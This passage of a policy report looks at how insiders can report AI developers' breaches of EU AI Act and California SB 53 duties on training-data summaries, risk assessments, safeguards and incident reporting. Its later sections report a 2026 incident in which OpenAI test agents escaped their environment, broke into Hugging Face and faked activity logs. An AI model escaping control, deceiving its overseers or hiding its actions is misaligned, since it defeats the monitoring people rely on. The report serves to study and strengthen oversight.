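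In the accord, the companies promised to introduce strong internal controls and to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would then evaluate the findings of the internal and external auditors, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). These steps are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it leaves open whether they should later become law.

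The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed to set up an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

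A serious audit could find a lot, since the auditor would presumably see internal records that no state official currently sees. But the findings go to the company's board, and the published commitments don't require sending them to the government. The accord will also increase the number of insiders. By January, six companies should have new monitoring teams and outside auditors who know whether the safety controls work, and some of them may learn things the board prefers to keep private.

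Congress could replace these promises with duties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would write the three states' approach into federal law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. OpenAI made a similar proposal that week for federal rules that would build on the state laws and then replace them, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Obernolte followed in July with a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress copied the state laws closely, the federal law would also lack a specific power to demand records.

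### What this leaves to insiders

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as giving government staff the power to gather information and considerable freedom in how they use it. The AI Office has both, whereas officials under the three state laws mostly wait for reports.

This affects how much evidence an insider has to bring. A message saying that nobody ran the biological-weapons test would be enough for the AI Office to demand the results file. The same message might be enough for California's attorney general to start an investigation, but lawyers deciding whether to use a subpoena or go to court would want more, such as the job records for those weeks or at least their exact location. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act's whistleblower protections as a way to bring out early warnings from inside the companies. In California,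 those warnings also have to supply some of the information that the AI Office can get by requesting it in Europe.

Federal officials depend on insiders even more. If a company gave CAISI a weaker version of a model than the one it planned to release, the testers might never notice. Knowingly deceiving federal officials can be a crime even when the testing is voluntary, but someone would have to tell the officials that they had tested the wrong model before they could act.

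## Reporting faults in technical documentation and training-data summaries

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Insiders can often tell when one of these documents is false. But before reporting that something is missing, they need to check whether the law requires it, because the rules on training data let developers be vague about much of it.

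### The four duties

The table follows the text of the European Commission's *Article 53* and the two annexes that list what the documents must contain, *Annex XI* and the Commission's *Annex XII*.

| Document | Main contents | Who sees it | Exemption for open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Design, training methods, test results, computing power, energy use, origin of the data and how the developer selected it | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
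| Information for companies that build on the model | Intended tasks, capabilities and limitations, architecture, input and output formats, type and origin of the data | Those companies | Yes |
| Copyright policy | How the developer complies with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | The developer's staff, and the AI Office if it asks | No |
| Summary of training content | Main sources of data, set out on the AI Office's template | Everyone | No |

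To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Models with systemic risk never qualify. If an engineer at a small open-source company discovers that nobody wrote any technical documentation, that is therefore probably not a breach, but a missing training summary would be.

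The copyright policy mostly concerns text and data mining, the copying of works so that a computer can analyse them. EU law allows this without permission unless the owner has opted out. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have promised that the crawlers they use to collect web pages will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers may not visit. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) notes that the Court of Justice has yet to rule on how the mining exception applies. Until it does, a developer and a publisher can disagree in good faith about what the policy has to achieve.

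### The training summary, field by field

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It doesn't cover material that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from it.

| Part of the template | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out |
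|---|---|---|
| General information | Model version, release date, types of data, size within a broad range, latest collection date, languages | Exact size and mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset, general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of data (text, images and so on) | Who the rightsholders are and what they supplied |
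| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Scraped data | Names and behaviour of crawlers, collection dates, kinds of website, top 10 percent of domains | The other domains, and all individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other services, and which services | How much data it used |
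| Synthetic data | Which AI models on the market generated it, and information about any others | How much data they generated |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books that the company scanned itself | A list of individual works |
| Data processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Details of internal practices |

The size ranges are very broad. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models process), so two developers could tick the same box even if one had used almost 10,000 times as much text as the other.

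A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public datasets the developer used for that type of data. Developers measure this after filtering and are not allowed to split a dataset to get below the limit. At most 33 datasets can exceed 3 percent, so a developer never has to name more than 33 large public datasets for any type of data. If a developer used 40 public text datasets of equal size, each would be 2.5 percent of the total, and the developer wouldn't have to name any of them.

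For scraped websites, the developer ranks domains by how much content it took from each and names the top 10 percent. Small and medium-sized companies name the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The list could easily omit a local newspaper with a modest archive. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders who ask about scraping of an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

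The domain list also covers only pages that the developer collected itself or had someone collect for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that downloads the archive must name it if it is large enough, but doesn't have to list the websites inside.

The Commission chose these limits partly to protect trade secrets. The summary will usually not show whether a company trained on a particular novel, even if the company filled in every field honestly.

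The training-data summary is due when the model goes on the EU market. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before 2 August 2025, so nobody can yet report a missing summary for one of those models as a breach. If a developer trains a released model on new data that changes the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

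### California's version

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish information about training data. It applies to generative AI released to the public in the state since 2022. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists 12 topics but has no template or thresholds.

Some of the topics go further than the EU's. Developers must disclose the "sources or owners" of their datasets, the dates they first used them, and whether the data includes personal information or anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent. But they don't have to name crawlers or list domains. The law has no general exemption for small companies or open models, though it does exempt some systems for security, aviation and national defence.

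An insider would find it harder to prove an omission under AB 2013 than under the EU template, because "sources" could mean a list of publishers or just "the public internet". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's California summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material, data from partners and information from users. An engineer who knows of a large book collection would have to argue that "public material" is too vague to cover it. Under the EU template, the same engineer could calculate whether the collection exceeds the 3 percent threshold.

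AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

xAI is trying to overturn the law. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial account of its sources could help competitors. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends.

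Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supports California and compares the disclosures to an ingredient label. OpenAI's and xAI's disclosures are less specific than a label that names each ingredient, because they describe only broad groups of data.

### Thin summaries and false ones

Outsiders can see that many EU training-data summaries are poor. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) quoted the training-data descriptions that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published with their new models. Each was about a paragraph long, and none came close to completing the template. Open Future suspected that the companies were waiting for someone else to go first, since enforcement was still eight months away.

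More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that none of the developers had named the specific websites they crawled, although the template requires it. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version, so readers couldn't check which pages that version contained. The lab later reported in *GPAI Training Transparency* that it had found 80 summaries and believed another 46 models should have one.

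The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades each training-data summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 6 out of 100 for transparency in the section on public datasets, and 0 for usefulness. Pleias, a small French company that trains on open data, got an A+ for both, so a developer can fill in the template well, at least if its data is uncontroversial.

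These grades aren't legal findings. A summary can follow the template closely and still get a low usefulness score, which measures whether it meets the needs of people such as rightsholders.

Suppose a developer has licences from 50 publishers. In its training-data summary, it ticks "yes" for licensed data, then "text", and doesn't name the publishers. The procurement manager who signed the contracts might find this uninformative, but the template requires no more, so there is no breach to report. If the developer had ticked "no", the contracts would prove the entry false.

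Vague wording falls in between. The lab criticises Microsoft for writing that it "may use" methods to filter out illegal content, because a reader can't tell whether it filtered the data for a particular model. An engineer who knows that it didn't could tell the AI Office to ask, though Microsoft could reply that it never claimed otherwise. The stronger complaint is that Microsoft has not described the measures it took, although the template requires this, and anyone who reads the page can make that complaint.

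### Who can see a false entry

Data engineers prepare the training data, so they are the most likely to notice that a source is missing. Their main record is the dataset manifest, which lists the files and versions used in a training run.

The people who run a company's crawlers know which websites it visited. Their logs can show how much a crawler downloaded from each domain, when, and whether it obeyed robots.txt. The logs can also reveal a false domain list or a crawler omitted from the summary. Contractors may do some of this work, and the template also covers crawling on a developer's behalf.

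Procurement staff have the contracts and invoices for purchased data. Lawyers know which licences forbid AI training, and they handle deletion orders from courts or the company's own legal department. If a manifest made after such an order still lists the files that were to be deleted, the company may have given a false account of how it removes illegal content.

A single record seldom proves the whole case. A crawl log shows that the company collected a page, but the page may have been filtered out before training. A manifest shows which files the company used, but not whether it had a licence for them. An engineer and a procurement manager may each have half of the evidence without knowing it.

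### A missing source

Suppose a large developer released a new model in the EU in October 2026. A data engineer there compares the manifest with the published summary and finds that the summary omits a free, downloadable collection of books. After filtering, the collection contained 960 billion tokens, or 12 percent of the 8 trillion tokens the company used from public text datasets.

The 3 percent threshold is 240 billion tokens. The collection is four times that size, so the company had to name it. Its failure to do so breaches Article 53(1)(d), which requires the company to publish the summary. If the collection had contained 200 billion tokens, the company would have had to describe it only in general terms.

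The answer also depends on how the company got the books. If it had licensed the same texts from publishers, it would have had to tick only two boxes. If it had bought them privately from a data broker and the dataset wasn't publicly known, a general description would have been enough. The engineer may see only a folder name in the manifest and need to find out where the files came from before deciding the summary is wrong.

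There may be an innocent explanation too. The manifest might belong to an abandoned training run, or the collection might be part of a larger dataset that the summary does name. The most useful evidence would be:

- the final manifest, with an identifier that matches the released model
- the size of each public text dataset after filtering
- a dated copy of the published summary
- drafts or messages that show how the company decided what to list

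The drafts could show whether an omission was a mistake or deliberate. If an early draft listed the book collection and a manager deleted that entry the day before publication, the company would find it hard to blame a spreadsheet error.

The AI Office could then send a request for information asking for the final manifest, the calculation behind the list of large datasets, and the part of the technical documentation that covers training data. Asking for the sizes of all public text datasets, without mentioning books, would help protect the engineer. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

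The technical documentation provides a second check, because it must explain where the data came from and how the company obtained and selected it. If it includes the books, the company has given the authorities and the public different accounts. If it also omits them, the company has probably breached Article 53(1)(a) too.

The Commission's notice allows the AI Office to verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, and the template requires the name of every large public dataset. The notice also rules out "a work-by-work assessment" and checks on whether a developer used specific content, so the company might object that the AI Office is not supposed to investigate individual works. That objection would be much stronger against an author who wanted the AI Office to find out whether one novel was in the collection.

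Whether the company was allowed to copy the books is a separate question of copyright law. The company could still lose a lawsuit over the books after correcting its summary, and it could win one even if it had paid a fine for the false summary.

### Which documents suit an insider's report

A false entry in the EU summary fits the four tests for a useful report very well (a clear duty, a breach that outsiders can't see, records that show it and an authority that can act). The thresholds make the duty fairly precise, the manifest can show the error, and the AI Office can demand a correction or impose a fine. A missing or half-empty summary is just as much a breach, but the AI Office can find it without an insider's help.

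The public never sees technical documentation, and the authorities see it only if they ask. A developer could release a model without writing any, then produce 80 pages within two weeks of a request from the AI Office and pretend they had existed all along. The file history would show when staff created the document. It is harder to judge whether documentation is detailed enough than whether it existed, because the amount of detail required depends on the model's size and risk.

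Companies that build on a model can complain about the information they receive, but an insider can report what the developer knew. For instance, the developer may have told customers that a model works reliably in Polish after its own tests had shown otherwise. The test results would be strong evidence, but the duty is to give customers "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, and how much the developer must tell them to meet it is open to argument.

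The copyright policy is the hardest of the four to assess. A developer with no policy is clearly in breach. A developer that has a good policy but whose crawler ignores robots.txt for a weekend can say that this was a mistake and that Article 53 only requires it to have a policy. Logs showing that the crawler ignored robots.txt for six months, together with a manager's instruction to carry on, would suggest that the policy existed only on paper. Website owners can sometimes see such visits in their own server logs, unless the crawler is disguised.

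California's summaries do worse than the EU's on the first test. The law clearly requires developers to publish a summary, but it is unclear how much detail the summary must include, and the courts could still narrow or strike down the law. An insider with proof of a lie, such as a false claim that the data contains no personal information, would have a much better case than one who thinks the summary is too general.

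### Suchir Balaji's account

The best-known insider account of training data predates all these duties. Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after almost four years as a researcher. That October he told The New York Times that he had helped gather and organise the internet data the company used to train its models, and that he had come to believe OpenAI's use of copyrighted material broke the law.

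In an essay on his website, Balaji argued that training ChatGPT on such material was unlikely to count as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. One of his main reasons was that ChatGPT's answers could compete with the works it had learned from. OpenAI replied that it used publicly available data in ways that fair use protected.

Balaji's complaint was about whether OpenAI's copying was legal. He did not accuse the company of omitting a source from a legally required document, and no such document existed at the time. He gave the public an insider's account of the data work, but only a court could decide whether he was right about fair use. An engineer with the same doubts about a model released in the EU today could also compare the model's data manifest with its published summary. If the summary omitted a large public dataset, the AI Office could act on that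 before the copyright question was settled.

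## Reporting faults in risk assessments, safeguards and incident reports

A false risk assessment can put a dangerous model on the market, while a false training-data summary mostly misleads people who want to know what a model learned from. If a company hides an incident, others can't prepare for the next one. The EU and California both regulate how developers test, protect and report on their most capable models. Insiders can often prove that a company broke these rules, but some of the rules are narrow, and others only require a company to keep promises that it worded itself.

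### The duties side by side

Article 55 of the AI Act mainly requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The article gives few details, so the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies the rest. SB 53 covers similar topics but leaves most of the details to each company. The table draws on METR's summary and the text of SB 53.

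| Subject | EU (Article 55 and the Code) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer writes it, sends it to the AI Office and follows it | A large developer writes it, publishes it and follows it |
| Report on each model | Goes to the AI Office before release and must justify why the risks are acceptable | Public by the day of release, with summaries of risk assessments and their results |
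| Outside evaluation | Expected for most new frontier models, and every six months for the most capable | No general duty, but the report must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| Security | Must at least stop non-state attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out | The developer must follow the practices in its framework |
| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
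| False statements | Fines for false answers to the Commission | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework |

California's ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a company can break it without writing anything untrue. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Its provision on catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the law sets fines only for large ones, so a smaller company that lies about its model's risks breaks the law without facing a penalty under it.

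The Code is more specific than SB 53 about outside evaluators. It recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release and, where security allows, access to a version with minimal safeguards. An evaluator who got only two days can compare that with the recommended 20, although the Code does not require that many.

### When a company departs from the Code

The Code is voluntary, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the AI Act, but not for breaching the Code alone.

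Signing the Code still has legal effects. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. If it stops following part of the Code, it has to show compliance with the corresponding duty in another way. Meta did not sign, so it has to do this for the whole article. METR notes that Article 55 requires such companies to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Under Article 101, the Commission also has to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

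Suppose a signatory releases a frontier model without any outside evaluation. It could answer that a separate internal team tested the model just as rigorously. If the AI Office accepts this, the company has departed from the Code but probably has not broken Article 55. If the internal team never did the tests, the company has broken Article 55, which applies whether or not a company has signed the Code. An insider should therefore tell the AI Office both which part of the Code the company ignored and what it did instead.

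California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a large developer had promised outside evaluation in its framework, skipping it would be a violation even if the internal tests were excellent.

### Four kinds of breach

| Breach | Who is likely to see it | Useful records | EU duty | California duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting of test results | Evaluation staff, outside evaluators | Job logs, saved outputs, drafts of the model report | Evaluate the model and assess its risks | Summarise results, make no misleading statements |
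| Release without a promised safeguard | Engineers who build safeguards or manage releases | Release checklists, configuration history, approval messages | Reduce systemic risks | Follow the framework |
| Weak protection of model weights | Security and infrastructure staff | Access lists, security test reports, exceptions that managers approved | Keep the model secure | Follow the framework |
| Late or missing incident report | On-call engineers, security staff, lawyers | Alerts, tickets, dated messages | Report serious incidents | Meet the 15-day or 24-hour deadline |

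### Selective test results

Suppose the evaluation team does run the biological-weapons test this time, and runs it 20 times. In 19 runs, the model helps only slightly. In the other run, an engineer gives the model better search tools and it completes most of the steps. The published report describes just the 19 runs and concludes that the model helps only slightly.

SB 53 requires a summary of the results, and omitting the worst one probably makes the summary misleading, even if every number in that report is accurate. In the EU, the company would have to justify to the AI Office why the model's risk is acceptable, which it couldn't honestly do without mentioning the run with better tools.

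The company may have had a good reason to leave the run out. If the engineer had accidentally given the model the answers, the run would be a poor measure of the model's abilities. The records can help show whether the reason was real, because a bug report filed before anyone saw the score is much more convincing than one filed the day before release.

Outside evaluators are also well placed to notice selective reporting because they can compare what they told the company with its published description of their findings. But they may not know about tests the company ran without them.

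### Promised safeguards and loose wording

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The framework required special safeguards for such models, for example to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

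OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI clarified this in the safety report released with the model. It said its tests had found no such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

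The Midas Project answered that an older, less capable OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used other tests as substitutes.

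An OpenAI engineer who thought the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards would have disagreed with the company's judgement. The attorney general would find it hard to win a case on that disagreement alone, because OpenAI could cite its tests and its advisory group. The case would be stronger if an engineer knew that the group had never seen the test results, because OpenAI's public explanation would then be false and the group's meeting records could prove it. Nothing public suggests that this happened.

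The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assess each new model in four risk categories, including loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three in each. But OpenAI assigned no tiers in its published reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

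OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't assess loss of control.

This second accusation is stronger because the promise is specific and anyone can see that the tiers are missing from OpenAI's reports. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers without publishing them or never assigned them, but the staff responsible for the assessments would know. If OpenAI did assign them, the fault may lie only in what it published. Otherwise, it may have released three versions of its models without the loss-of-control assessment it had promised.

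Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies can choose their own rules and only have to follow them. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". Being bound by their own rules gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one company promises not to release a model until outside experts have spent 200 hours trying to get dangerous instructions from it, and another promises to "take outside testing into account". The first company is much easier to sue, even if both do the same amount of testing.

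SB 53 requires a framework to describe ten subjects, including how the company sets risk thresholds and decides whether to release a model. New York will require more detailed frameworks from January. But companies can change their frameworks, and SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a significant change and its reasons. It could drop a safeguard the day before a release and tell the public several weeks later. If managers changed the framework only after the release, the document's edit history would show that the company had violated the version in force at the time.

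### Weak protection of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that no more than 40 employees can download the weights and that a second person must approve each download. A security engineer then finds that 600 accounts have access and that someone switched off the approval step in March. The access list provides most of the evidence the engineer needs to show that the developer broke its promises.

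In the EU, the Code gives the AI Office a more specific standard than Article 55's requirement of "adequate" protection, because signatories must set a security goal that covers at least non-state attackers and insiders. If a company hired security testers to act as a criminal gang and they copied the model's weights within two days, their report would be strong evidence that the company had missed the goal. A signed decision to postpone repairs until after a product launch would show that managers knew about the weaknesses.

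Thieves can also use such a report, so an insider who contacts an authority can say that the document exists, who wrote it and when, and leave the technical details out of the first message.

### Which incidents companies must report

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
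- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under California's SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable without causing harm. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the company would have to tell the state only if the theft led to death or injury. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days, even if no one was hurt.

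The part of SB 53 that protects employees defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the reporting rules do, because it also includes theft of model weights that damages property. Staff may therefore be responsible for managing the risk of an incident that their company doesn't have to report.

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. Companies have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send an update at least every 4 weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

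In California, a developer that learns more after its first report on an incident "may" amend the report but doesn't have to. If an engineer finds out in week three that the incident was much worse than the company told the state, the company has no fixed deadline for correcting its report. However, the ban on misleading statements might apply if the company knew the truth when it filed.

The Office of Emergency Services keeps individual reports confidential, but from 1 January 2027 it must produce anonymised information about them each year. If the first edition listed no incidents, an engineer who had seen a reportable one in 2026 would have good reason to think that their company had not reported it.

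### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI switched off some safeguards to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws at their best. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. They escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

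The table gives the main dates from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the security test but advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
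| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises a further alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

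OpenAI went public one day after it made the connection, but some of its staff had seen agents misbehaving more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that its incident response leaders did not understand at the time how significant the agents' communication with each other was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI found evidence that its training might have encouraged some of the behaviour.

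An insider's report would have been most valuable in late June, when the on-call staff knew about the escape but the attack had not yet happened. After 21 July, the public knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, but not who at the company had known about the earlier warnings or how they had responded.

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit AI safety groups, published the main outside review, a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI limited what they could examine. The review covered only 7 to 13 July according to Fortune (2026), or 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. Neither period includes the warning signs in May or OpenAI's response after the attack. Mission Local also reports that the researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the incident.

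More incidents emerged later. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three critics of OpenAI, describes a pattern of late disclosure. OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

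At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the billion-dollar scale of a catastrophic risk, so the attack could count only as deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for deception in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each uncertain.

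The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available method to complete the task. It was not yet publicly known whether they had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries fell far short of the mass harm that the law describes.

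The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR's analysis found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Falsifying a log is a fairly clear way to deceive a developer and undermine its monitoring. Snow had given the state's view 16 days before the analysis came out. It is still doubtful that the attack meets the risk condition, but SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the sources of catastrophic risk, and this attack involved both.

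If the attack was reportable, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovering it. If discovery came on 20 July, when the company connected its agents with Hugging Face, the report was due on 4 August. A prosecutor might argue that the relevant deception began with the takeover that staff found on 5 July, which would make the report due on 20 July. Only internal tickets and messages could show how much staff understood on each date.

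Under the EU's Code, the attack would count as a serious cybersecurity breach, because the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code. Signatories must report such a breach within five days, so OpenAI's deadline would have been around 25 July.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also notes that OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

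GPT-5.6 Sol complicates this argument. OpenAI writes that agents using GPT-5.6 ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and read private data. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, before the attack. If that preview was available in the EU, the Commission could argue that a model already on the market took part in the attack. OpenAI would probably reply that the test version had fewer safeguards than the version it sold.

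OpenAI has used the EU's reporting system for a milder event, in which OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki. Nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It is unclear which duty OpenAI thought it was meeting, and the company may have filed the report as a precaution.

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report stolen model weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They argue that under current laws, officials must know how dangerous an incident was before they can receive the information they need to judge the danger. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53.

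### The state's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated and sued OpenAI even though state officials thought SB 53 had not required a report. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He filed the lawsuit in November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

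The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

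The complaint also differs from OpenAI's report on how the company found out about the attack. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's report says an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that led the company to contact Hugging Face. The alert and the first messages between the two companies should show how OpenAI found out.

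The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, even a subpoena may not produce the important records quickly. An insider could help by identifying specific incident tickets, or by explaining what the company counts as a loss of control, since the total of 80 could be much higher or lower under a different definition.

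### How the breaches compare

A missing safeguard is the strongest case under the four tests if the company promised it in precise terms in its framework. The duty is then clear, outsiders often can't see whether a safeguard is running, a configuration file can prove that it wasn't, and California's attorney general can sue. If the framework is loosely worded, the same facts may support only a complaint that the company was careless.

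Selective reporting of results is almost as strong a ground for a whistleblower report. Whether it is a violation depends less on the company's framework, because SB 53 directly bans misleading statements. It is also nearly impossible to detect from outside the company. The main difficulty is proving that the company had no good scientific reason to leave a result out.

Weak security is easier to document than to judge. An insider who reports it has a stronger case in the EU, where Article 55 requires adequate protection whatever the company has promised. In California, the insider first has to identify a commitment in the company's framework that the company has broken.

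Incident reports have the clearest deadlines, and alerts and tickets record exact times. But California defines a reportable incident so narrowly that a very alarming event may not qualify. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to report the agents' escape in late June would have had excellent records of it, but it probably would not have met the definition. The engineer might have done better to check what OpenAI's framework promised about models that get around oversight during internal use, which SB 53 requires every framework to cover. If OpenAI had promised to stop a test after an escape, continuing the test would have breached the framework even before the agents reached Hugging Face.

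## Dangers that break no law

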